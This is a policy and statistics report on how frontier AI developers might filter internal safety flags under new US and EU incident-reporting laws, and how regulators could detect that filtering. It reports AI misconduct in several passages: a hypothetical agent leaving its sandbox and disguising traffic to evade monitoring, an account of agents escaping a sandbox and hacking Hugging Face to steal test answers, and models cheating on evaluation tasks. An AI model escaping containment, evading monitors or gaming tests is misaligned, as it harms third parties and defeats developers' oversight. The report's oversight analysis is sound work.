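# Detecting legal filtering of internal safety reports at frontier AI developers

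## Internal safety reports, reporting laws and what legal filtering is

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff see problems that outsiders do not, such as models that cheat on tests or security controls that fail. A flag is a safety concern that a staff member raises inside the company, whether in a passing chat message or a formal complaint. Until recently, the company alone decided what to do with a flag. California now has a reporting mandate, which is a legal duty to tell a government body about specified AI incidents within a deadline. New York and Illinois will have one from 1 January 2027, and the European Union imposes a similar duty through its AI Act.

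A reporting mandate gives governments information they would otherwise lack. It also gives internal safety flags new legal weight, because what an engineer writes may later help to prove that the company knew of an incident and did not report it. People who know this may word a flag differently, send it to someone else, or not write it at all. Legal filtering is a change that somebody makes in whether, how or where a flag is recorded, because of the legal consequences of recording it. Regulators who rely on these reports need to know whether this happens at frontier developers and how to detect it.

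### One flag, from chat message to government

Suppose an engineer reads the logs from an overnight test of an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. The agent should have stayed inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access, but the logs show requests to an outside server. The engineer posts in the team's chat that the agent got out of the sandbox overnight and seems to have disguised its traffic to evade monitoring.

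In triage, the colleague on call opens an incident ticket, pastes in the message, sets a provisional severity and asks the infrastructure team to cut the connection. If the severity is high, an in-house lawyer has to work out whether the company must tell anyone outside. Then someone, perhaps a safety lead or a committee, classifies the event. If they call it a "critical safety incident", the term in the American state laws, the company sends a short report to a government office, but if they call it a "misconfigured sandbox", the engineers fix the sandbox and close the ticket.

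The escalation record is the original record of how a flag was handled. It contains the flag's text, time, author and recipients, every later edit, the classification and the decision. Everyone who handles the flag can add to the record, and nearly everyone can also remove information from it.

### The legal duties along the way

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI had publicly crossed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. Newer models have probably put more developers over the threshold.

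Under the statute, in the copy that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

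- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation meant to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

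Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping its developer's or user's control.

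The report to the state only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident arose from the company's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but is not required to.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to run a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can anonymously disclose a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, according to the Labor Code section published by FindLaw. The company must send the person who made a disclosure a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the disclosure.

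Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI, this definition could cover only the safety team or much of the workforce, since anyone in information security helps to guard the model weights, and a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. Employees who are not covered are still protected by California's general whistleblower law when they report a breach of SB 53 itself.

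The threshold for using the internal channel is far lower than the threshold for reporting to the state. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists, even if nobody has been harmed. So the engineer's flag could belong in the anonymous channel even though the company has no duty to report it to the state. The whistleblower and reporting chapters also define "critical safety incident" differently. A theft of weights that causes only property loss counts as one under the whistleblower chapter but not under the chapter that sets the company's duty to report.

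New York's amended law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), has the same four-part definition and a much shorter deadline. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes as closely modelled on the California and New York laws. Like California, Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines covered employees in nearly the same words as California's law. The Illinois act also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith disclosures, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so it doesn't require developers to maintain an internal channel.

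The EU's rules also cover models trained with less computation, down to 10^25 operations, and focus less on mass casualties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, sets out the reporting deadlines in the Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can comply with the AI Act. Companies that decline to sign the Code must show compliance by other means. Signatories with an unresolved incident must send the European AI Office an intermediate report at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolution, with an analysis of root causes and the chain of events. They must also keep the documentation for at least five years. SB 53's only retention duty covers information that a developer blacks out of its published documents, so it does not oblige anyone to keep the engineer's chat message.

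| Law | Position in October 2026 | Time allowed for a report | Duties about reporting inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymous channel, monthly updates to the reporter, quarterly sharing with officers and directors |
| New York RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None |
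| Illinois SB 315 | Begins 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymous channel, monthly updates, quarterly summaries |
| EU AI Act, through the Code of Practice | Signatories committed since August 2025, enforcement due from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Channels for concerns, no retaliation, yearly notice of the whistleblower policy |

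### Why the trigger gives a reason to control the words

The engineer wrote that the agent left the sandbox and disguised its traffic. Nobody was killed or injured, so under the state laws only the deception category is left, and the word "disguised" might bring the event within it. If the ticket reads "unexpected outbound traffic from a misconfigured firewall", the event as described has no reportable element. Both descriptions might be defensible before anyone has read the logs closely.

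The reporting deadline is also open to interpretation. SB 53 gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define discovery. It could mean the engineer's post at 9:40, the opening of the ticket, or a lawyer's conclusion ten days later that the event meets the definition, which would make the deadline ten days later. A company that favours the last reading has a reason to keep conclusions out of writing until it is ready to draw them.

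New York narrows that gap. Its 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from the developer's learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has. Putting off the determination therefore gains little. But the chat message now matters more, since it is the best evidence of which facts the company had on Tuesday. A clock that runs from facts weakens the motive to classify slowly and strengthens the motive to leave facts unwritten. (This is an inference from the text. The New York clock has not started, and there is no behaviour to observe yet.)

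Besides requiring reports, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and bars large developers from misleading others about whether they comply with their own published safety framework. It makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A flag that contradicts a published claim can make it harder to rely on this exception, because it shows what somebody at the company had already been told. The fines look like a weak motive for filtering. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue, and New York and Illinois go up to $3 million for repeat violations. Company lawyers may well worry more about lawsuits by injured parties, who can demand internal documents.

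Triggers can also discourage companies from looking for risks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the example of a duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. SB 53 comes close to this. Large developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the depth of those assessments depends largely on a framework that the developer wrote itself.

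### Legal review, legal privilege and six forms of filtering

A careful company asks a lawyer to compare the facts with the statute, so a lawyer's involvement is not itself evidence of filtering. The useful test is whether the flag would have been recorded in the same words, at the same time and for the same people if recording it had no legal consequences. Proper legal review usually passes this test because the lawyer adds an opinion to the escalation record and leaves the original unchanged. Filtering changes the original or prevents it from being written. It need not be illegal or cynical, and an engineer trained in careful writing may do it without noticing.

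Legal privilege, the rule that confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice can be kept from courts, regulators and auditors, makes the line harder to see. The justification is that people would otherwise be less candid with their lawyers, who would then give bad advice about compliance. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that a company's privilege can cover what employees below senior management tell its lawyers. The court also held that privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. If a regulator asks the engineer under oath whether the agent reached an outside server, the engineer cannot refuse to answer because a lawyer was also told. An old chat message does not become privileged when someone forwards it to the legal department. But privilege can hide the discussion that follows, in which people often work out what the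 event meant.

Filtering can take six forms, each of which has an innocent twin.

The simplest form of legal filtering is not writing things down. For example, a manager sees a message raising a safety concern and replies "call me", and all further discussion happens by voice. This is often sensible during a live incident because talking is faster. With filtering, however, nobody writes up the incident afterwards, which somebody would do after an ordinary emergency. Often the concern never reaches the chat, so an investigator has no original message to compare with later records.

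Rewording keeps the flag but changes its content. A reviewer may rightly ask the engineer to separate observation from inference, because the logs can support "the requests used an unusual encoding" but may not support "it tried to deceive us". A good correction makes the record more exact and preserves the first version, whereas a filtering edit removes facts that bear on the legal test. For example, if "disguised traffic" is changed to "network anomaly", a reader can no longer tell that anyone suspected concealment.

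Classifying an event below the reporting threshold changes its label but not the text of the report. Most events at a developer do fall below the statutory threshold, so a low label is usually right. It becomes filtering when people choose the label first and find reasons afterwards, or when they treat an open question, such as whether the event materially increased catastrophic risk, as though the answer were no. A company can also build such filtering into its procedures by using a severity scale whose top grade almost no event can reach.

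Routing a report under legal privilege moves the discussion into the lawyers' files. Asking counsel for advice is ordinary, and the factual investigation can continue in the ticket. Routing becomes filtering when the investigation itself moves, either because engineers stop updating the ticket and send their findings to counsel, or because they copy in a lawyer who gives no advice to shield the messages from disclosure.

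Legal filtering can take the form of delay. California's 15-day reporting deadline leaves time to check facts, and a check with an owner and an end date is ordinary review. But if a ticket stays "under investigation" for weeks with no further work, or if staff hold back a conclusion they have already reached so that the date of discovery falls later, the delay is more likely due to the legal deadline than to fact-checking.

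Narrowing the audience restricts who can read the flag. Security teams routinely do this for good reason, since details of an unpatched vulnerability are dangerous if widely shared, and a complaint that names a colleague deserves discretion. It becomes filtering when it excludes people who need the information for safety work, or those most likely to pass it on. The reporting route also affects who sees a concern. SB 53's quarterly summaries cover disclosures made through the formal internal process, so a concern that a manager moves back into ordinary chat does not have to reach the directors.

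These forms can stand in for one another. A company that bans edits to tickets may find its staff making more phone calls.

### The case that the laws increase flagging

The opposite effect is at least as plausible in theory. LawAI argues that anonymity encourages internal reporting by lowering the risk of retaliation. It also argues that the monthly update reassures the person who reported and helps them see when the response is inadequate and they should report outside the company. The quarterly summaries put concerns before directors who might otherwise never hear of them. And because any employee may lawfully tell the authorities that the company has failed to report an incident, managers have a reason to tell staff when they have reported one, if only to avoid needless complaints to the Attorney General.

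Deadlines also encourage internal reporting. A company that must report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that it occurred needs to hear quickly what its engineers have seen. Its compliance officers therefore have good reason to ask staff to flag events early and often, including events that turn out to be trivial. Before the mandate, an engineer might have restarted the test without reporting such an event.

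LawAI also lists reasons the channels might not work well. The statute does not stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, and a small pool of eligible users makes that easier. If the in-house legal team owns the channel, staff may reasonably notice that those lawyers owe their duty to the company. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone who reports a hunch in good faith and loses their anonymity may therefore have no claim under the new provision. The Labor Commissioner's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue.

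Both sides make legal arguments about incentives without measuring what staff do. Both effects could occur at the same company, with staff disclosing more through the formal channel and being less candid in chat. The number of flags would then rise while the record of what staff actually thought got worse.

### Did the Hugging Face incident have to be reported?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for openly available AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out the attack, using its model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI's researchers had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. They had switched off the safety classifiers that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox. The agents found a previously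 unknown software vulnerability, used it to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that the incident was arguably not reportable under the state definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse, so they do not apply. The fourth category covers deception. The agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen information against their developer's test, but they may simply have used every available means, and the facts public in July did not show whether they had hidden anything. The exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply, because the evaluation in which the incident occurred aimed to elicit cyber skills in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk, since the damage was limited and nobody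 was hurt.

That last step is open to challenge. An autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control are two of the three things the statute lists in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the agents did both. A regulator could reasonably argue that the event demonstrated the kind of risk the law addresses, though on a far smaller scale. But a careful lawyer could honestly argue either side in a memo, so an outsider could not tell from the classification alone whether legal filtering had taken place. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, a serious cybersecurity breach is its own category and does not depend on deaths or a finding of deception. It is less clear from Kodama and Chen's summary whether that category covers a breach of another company's systems during an internal test.

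An event of this size may fall outside the state mandates, and most smaller ones do. Arnold and Llerena mention an earlier METR finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest test tasks, sometimes elaborately. Many events at a developer will be near misses, which could have caused reportable harm but did not. The state laws require a report of a near miss only if it falls under the deception category, even if the company has documented it well.

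OpenAI published its account of the incident anyway. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information will draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This gives companies a reason to keep flags quiet even where they have no duty to report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot use the state's files to check whether a developer sent one. A developer that had a similar incident and told nobody might have broken no reporting duty, and the state's files would not show whether its engineers had documented the incident internally.

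## Why a fall in reports does not show suppression by itself

Suppose a regulator gets access to a developer's internal files and finds 60 flags in the quarter before a reporting mandate took effect and 45 in the quarter after. The law may have made people less willing to raise flags, but the count could also have fallen because the models misbehaved less often or the monitoring got worse.

### Four terms behind every count

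The number of flags on record is a product:

> recorded flags = events × chance of noticing × willingness to speak × chance that the flag is recorded as made

Events are things worth flagging, such as an agent leaving its sandbox. The chance of noticing is the share of events that a staff member sees and recognises as a problem. Willingness to speak is the share of noticed events that someone raises. The final term is the share of raised concerns whose original content survives in the escalation record. Multiplying these three shares gives the capture rate, the share of events for which a flag exists.

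Legal filtering affects both whether staff are willing to report a concern and how they record it. Some keep a hunch to themselves, while others phone instead of typing or reword the ticket. A reworded report still has a ticket, so a company that counts tickets may see no change even when filtering is heavy.

Suppose there are 200 events in a quarter, staff notice half of them and raise three-quarters of what they notice, and the developer faithfully records 80 per cent of what they raise. That makes 60 recorded flags. The count falls to 45 if events drop to 150, which is good news. It also falls to 45 without that improvement if staff notice only 37.5 per cent of events, if they raise only about 56 per cent of what they notice, or if the developer faithfully records only 60 per cent of what they raise.

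Reports can fall because fewer events occurred or because a smaller share of them was reported. Statisticians call the difficulty of separating these explanations from the counts alone an identification problem. In the standard model, set out in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution (the usual distribution for counts of independent events) with mean λ, and each event has a probability p of being reported. The reported count then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp. An average of 200 events with 30 per cent reported and an average of 100 events with 60 per cent reported therefore both produce an average of 60 reports, with the same variation around it. Ten more years of counts would give a more precise estimate of λp but would not help to separate λ from p.

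American colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults that students report each year, and the total rose by nearly 50 per cent between 2014 and 2018 while student numbers barely changed. Bradshaw and Blei (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* that either more assaults or more students coming forward could explain the rise. To tell these apart, they used a national survey that asks people about crimes whether or not they went to the police, and concluded that reporting rates had probably risen. The survey's estimates were rough, ranging from 1.2 to 10.1 assaults per 1,000 people aged 18 to 20 over those years. A useful answer requires some outside information of this kind. Earlier work that they cite found that if an analyst assumes nothing about the reporting rate, the expected number of true events is infinite, because the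 data cannot exclude a reporting rate close to zero.

A mandate could plausibly change both how many events occur and how many are reported. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) shows that a model correcting for under-reporting cannot determine on its own whether a factor changed the events or the reporting.

The four terms are also less independent than the formula suggests. Researchers on workplace injuries use a longer version of the chain, which *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes as a series of filters. A worker has to realise that he is hurt, connect the injury to the job, think it worth reporting and tell a supervisor, who has to accept the claim and log it. Severe cases pass each filter more easily, so the official log contains fewer cases than occurred, and those cases are more severe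 on average. In one study that the paper reviews, more than 85 per cent of 98 industrial workers had work-related injuries or illness, and fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported one.

Filtering can also happen at the last step, when reports are logged. In 1997 the US workplace-safety regulator cited a plastics plant whose human resources manager logged only injuries that needed hospital treatment, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. The plant's injury count could therefore look good even if workers reported every injury.

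### Better-led wards, more recorded errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher on organisations, joined a study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected better-led nursing units to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, the study randomly selected eight units from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error data, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

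Better-led units had higher rates of detected errors, which ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. The error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with staff ratings of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with ratings of the unit's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Sicker patients did not explain the pattern.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the open units were more willing to reveal errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes nurse managers in those units who often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes, while a nurse in a punitive unit said she had been made to feel like a two-year-old. The most telling evidence is that coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports. Its correlation with errors that the chart review also found, whose detection did not depend on anyone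 speaking up, was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

With eight units, even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. A direct survey measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was also not statistically significant. Edmondson wrote that actual and detected errors are "confounded inextricably", so her data cannot show whether the open units made fewer mistakes, only that a low count of detected errors was not evidence of fewer mistakes.

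A much larger study found a weaker version of the same pattern. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, compared incident reports from English hospital trusts with their death rates and staff surveys. Reporting had almost no correlation with risk-adjusted mortality (−0.01). Trusts whose staff said that reporting was encouraged filed more reports (0.26), and trusts whose staff said that people were punished filed fewer (−0.18). These correlations are small, so climate explains only part of the variation in reporting, but Howell and colleagues advise against judging a hospital's safety by its reporting rate. The study is less useful on legal exposure because its conclusion doesn't match its regression tables. The conclusion links more reporting to fewer litigation claims, but the tables show no significant link between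 claims and total reports, and a positive link between claims and reports of harm.

The AI developer with the most internal safety reports may be the one where employees feel most able to raise concerns, and a regulator who counts those reports against it would punish it for that.

### What each cause would do to the numbers

Several measures together can distinguish some of the possible causes of a fall in reports, which a single count cannot do. The predictions below are deductions from the four-term model and the hospital and factory evidence, and data from a developer could contradict them. "Reportable incidents" are events that the company itself classifies as reportable, and "outside complaints" are complaints by staff to a regulator, a court or the press.

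| Cause | Total flags | Near misses | Reportable incidents | Anonymous share | Outside complaints | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer systems | Down | Down | Down | Flat | Flat or down | Flat or better |
| Worse detection | Down | Down most | Down a little, some surfacing late | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Fear of retaliation | Down | Down most | Down a little | Up | Up | More staff say that speaking up is risky |
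| Legal filtering | Flat or down | Down, or up if staff downgrade serious events | Down most | Flat or up | Up | Flat on fear; more staff say that records differ from what they raised |
| Change in definitions | Sudden step, up or down | Sudden step | Sudden step | Flat | Flat | Flat |

When people are afraid or monitoring is poor, reports of near misses fall the most, because near misses are the easiest events to overlook and keep quiet about. Legal filtering should cause the largest drop in reports of events close to the legal threshold.

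Safer systems and worse detection are the hardest explanations for a fall in reports to tell apart. In both cases staff are content, nobody complains outside, and there are fewer flags. The difference shows only when an undetected problem surfaces later, perhaps because a customer or a victim finds it. Until then, an analyst needs a way to find events without relying on staff, such as comparing flags with events that an auditor finds in the raw logs. Faster repairs can also reduce the number of flags. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) models residents' reports of problems, where the count depends partly on how long each incident stays open to reporting. A developer that fixes a leaky sandbox within an hour may collect fewer flags about it than one that takes a week, even if their staff are equally candid.

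Fear and legal filtering also overlap, and a manager who tells staff to be careful what they put in writing may cause both. A survey is the most useful way to tell them apart, if it asks both whether staff are afraid to raise concerns and whether those concerns are changed before they reach the ticket. Staff who feel safe raising a concern may still know that it will be changed, and a survey that asks only about fear would miss this. The share of reports made anonymously is currently a poor guide in California, where it may rise simply because the channel that SB 53 requires is new.

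An analyst cannot tell filtering by classification from an ordinary change in definitions using report counts alone, because a company can filter reports by changing its definitions. A company may also have honest reasons to redraw its severity scale. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident when it surveyed the field in July 2025, and new laws now supply several. A developer would naturally adjust its categories when a mandate arrives, which is also when an analyst is looking for filtering. The analyst can separate the two by applying the old definitions to the new flags, but only if the original text of those flags survives.

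Workplace injuries are far easier to define than AI safety concerns, but counts of them can still be incomplete. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* lists possible reasons, including employee fear, employers unaware of the rules, complex definitions and disputes over responsibility.

### Sixty flags, then forty-five

Before anyone argues about causes, the fall has to be larger than chance would produce. Under the Poisson model the variance of a count equals its mean, and the variance of the difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances. The two quarters give an estimate of 60 + 45 = 105, so

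z = (60 − 45) / √105 ≈ 1.5

The z value is the size of the difference in standard errors, and the usual threshold for calling a difference real is 1.96. If nothing underlying had changed, a gap this large in either direction would still appear in about one comparison in seven. The count would have to fall from 60 to 40 or below to pass the threshold.

The same proportional fall at a company with ten times as many flags, from 600 to 450, gives a z of 4.6, which chance would almost never produce. A small developer has to wait to collect enough flags. If its true rate dropped from 60 to 45 a quarter, comparing one quarter before the drop with one quarter after would miss it about seven times in ten. Comparing four quarters on each side would catch it about five times in six.

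That calculation is optimistic because flags are not independent. One alarming overnight run can prompt a dozen people to post. If such clumping doubles the variance, z drops to about 1.0 and the wait roughly doubles. Testing many measures also produces false alarms. An analyst who tests all six columns of the table every quarter runs 24 tests a year and should expect about one.

The comparison also depends on growth in agent runs. If runs rose by half between the two quarters, a steady rate of flags would have produced more than 60 in the second quarter, so 45 would be a large shortfall (z is about 3.6). But problems may not grow in proportion to runs. Bradshaw and Blei faced the same issue with student numbers and had their model estimate the relationship instead of assuming it was linear.

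Reportable incidents are even rarer, so counting them is almost useless for detecting suppression. A year with none is statistically compatible with a true rate of three a year.

More quarters of data reduce the noise in report counts, but they can't separate the number of events from the rate at which staff report them. A second data source can help by measuring one factor separately. A staff survey can estimate willingness to report, and automatic alerts can supply a set of events that the company certainly captured. The 2018 framework for under-reported counts uses complete counts of that kind to separate events from reporting.

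### Comparing concerns the mandate covers with those it does not

To isolate the effect of a mandate, an analyst would use difference-in-differences. This method compares how reports about concerns the mandate covers changed after it took effect with how reports about other concerns changed over the same period. Covered concerns might be about models deceiving their developers or escaping control, and uncovered ones about privacy bugs or unreliable features.

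Suppose covered flags fall from 60 to 45, which is 75 per cent of their old level, and uncovered flags fall from 80 to 76, which is 95 per cent. The mandate's apparent effect is then 0.75 / 0.95, a fall of about 21 per cent. Using a control group removes anything that affected both kinds of concern, such as a hiring freeze or a busy release season, but it also adds noise. The z for this result is only 0.9, and an analyst would need about nine quarters of data both before and after the mandate for a good chance of detecting the effect. Few developers will have two years of comparable records from before the mandate.

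Teams can also be compared. In California, however, the duty to report an incident does not depend on who noticed it, so comparing covered employees with contractors is more useful for studying the whistleblower protections than for studying the reporting deadline.

The comparison rests on several assumptions, and frontier AI strains most of them:

- Both kinds of concern would have moved in parallel without the mandate. This is doubtful, because more capable agents probably produce more escapes and deceptions but not more privacy bugs. Covered flags ought then to be rising, and a level count could hide a good deal of filtering. Several quarters of parallel movement beforehand would make the assumption easier to accept.
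- The mandate leaves uncovered concerns alone. If the legal department trains the whole company in careful writing, both groups go quiet and the comparison understates the effect.
- Nothing else struck only the covered concerns at about the same time. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is an obvious problem, since any developer that read about it had reason to tighten its sandboxes and to ask staff for more reports.
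- Staff did not change their habits early. Lawyers tend to brief people before a law begins, so the analyst may have to drop the last quarter or two before the date.

Türkiye offers a partial example. A 2012 law widened employers' duties to record and report occupational injuries and diseases, and Ekimci Deniz, Töreyin and Akgün (2026), in *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law*, tracked both from 2007 to 2024. They chose their break points before inspecting the data, so they could not pick the dates that gave the best result. Recorded injuries jumped by 584 per 100,000 insured workers when the law began, from a rate of 627 the year before. Recognised diseases, which need a doctor's diagnosis and a ruling by a health board, showed no significant jump.

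The law covered both streams, so neither is a true control, and the study cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed in 2013. It does show that a reporting duty can sharply increase a count. Over the whole period, recorded injuries grew ninefold while deaths from injuries grew by 82 per cent and the workforce doubled, which suggests that much of the increase came from recording a larger share of injuries.

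An assessor should decide which flags count as covered from their original text, without knowing their dates, rather than rely on the company's own labels. If staff relabel an escape as a misconfigured sandbox, the covered count drops by one and the uncovered count rises by one, so the difference between them changes by two. If the assessor's sorting shows no fall in covered concerns while the company's labels show a large one, people are still raising those concerns and the company is classifying them differently.

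## Report volumes before and after legal exposure changed

The Turkish law pushed employers to record more injuries, and the recorded total jumped. Legal filtering comes instead from fear that someone will use a written report against its author or the company. The closest tests are the few cases where a government added or removed that threat while someone was counting reports. In most of them, the counting method changed at about the same time as the law.

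### Immunity for American pilots, 1968 to 1971

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes American flight rules and punishes pilots who break them, so a pilot who reported a near mid-air collision in the 1960s could be confessing to a violation. The agency had encouraged voluntary reports since 1959. In January 1968 it offered immunity to anyone who reported such an event, through the *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a notice to pilots and controllers.

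Under the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), the notice that extended the immunity policy to the end of 1971, the agency would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. One pilot's report therefore protected the other pilot and the controller too. On written request, the FAA would also keep the report and the names in it from the public.

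The FAA said it adopted the immunity policy because it had information that many incidents went unreported for fear of enforcement. A year into the programme, the agency called the reporting "successful" in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968). Neither notice gives a count of reports, so the claim that immunity increased reporting rests on the judgement of the officials who ran the programme.

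Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because the FAA did more than remove the threat of punishment. It also announced a special study, promised confidentiality and handed out a reporting form with prepaid postage, and any of these could have produced more reports. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) records that the agency ended the immunity and cancelled the form on the same date, 31 December 1971. If reports fell in 1972, the cause could have been fear of punishment, the lack of a form, or both.

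According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that reproduces entries from the FAA's own chronology, the agency officially ended the policy because later data had confirmed the findings of its 1969 report, so it no longer needed the immunity. The FAA wanted to know where near collisions happened, not whether pilots were speaking freely, and it had the information it needed once the answer stopped changing. Measuring candour would have required continuing to collect reports on the same form after the immunity ended.

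The same chronology shows how uneven reporting can be even when nobody fears punishment. Most of the hazardous near misses that pilots reported in 1968 occurred in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, studied that year's 38 mid-air collisions and found that most happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without air traffic control. The difference may be real, since controllers can stop a near miss from becoming a collision. But the FAA also asked pilots to report by radio to an air traffic facility, which is easier for a pilot who is already talking to one. Similarly, most flags at an AI developer could come from the teams with the best monitoring.

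Immunity also brought in few reports when pilots distrusted the agency that collected them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that many in aviation believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data from its near-collision study. When the FAA started a wider programme in 1975, again with immunity, most aviation organisations opposed it and few reports arrived. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The legal protection was much the same in both years, but the recipient had changed and pilots' organisations had by then agreed to recommend the scheme to their members.

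### Near misses that the FAA received but did not log

The number of reports can also change without a change in the law. In 1981 the government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike, and in the following years the FAA often cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987), an analysis for the US Congress, describes how a consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to get the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that a significant number had never been entered in the national database. The FAA later acknowledged that near-collision reports had been rising steadily since the strike.

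The cause was a step in the procedure. Until 1985 the agency logged a report only after an inspector had investigated it. Inspectors never investigated some reports, and others did not reach headquarters at all. From January 1985 the FAA required its field offices to forward every preliminary report at once, logged each on receipt and gave inspectors 90 days to investigate. It then revised the earlier totals:

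| Year | Reports first published | Reports after revision | Share missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 286 | 475 | 40% |
| 1984 | 299 | 589 | 49% |

The first figures show an increase of 13 reports between the two years, which could easily be due to chance. The revised figures show an increase of 114, or 24 per cent, which would very rarely happen by chance (z is about 3.5 under the Poisson model). An analyst with only the published series would have concluded that there was no real change in report volume.

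Moore's account doesn't suggest that anyone hid these reports to avoid legal trouble, and a slow procedure that lost reports explains the gap well enough. Anyone looking for legal filtering could mistake ordinary bad record-keeping for it, since bad record-keeping can remove nearly half of a series. A developer that counts flags only after triage is using the FAA's old procedure, and its total will depend on how quickly and willingly people classify events. Counting flags on receipt avoids this problem.

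Pilots and crews reported 758 near collisions in 1985, 29 per cent more than the revised 1984 figure. The FAA insisted that nobody should compare totals from before and after the correction, because it had also put new emphasis on reporting. Air traffic was growing as well. But there were 24 mid-air collisions in 1985, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

### Denmark's compulsory and confidential reports

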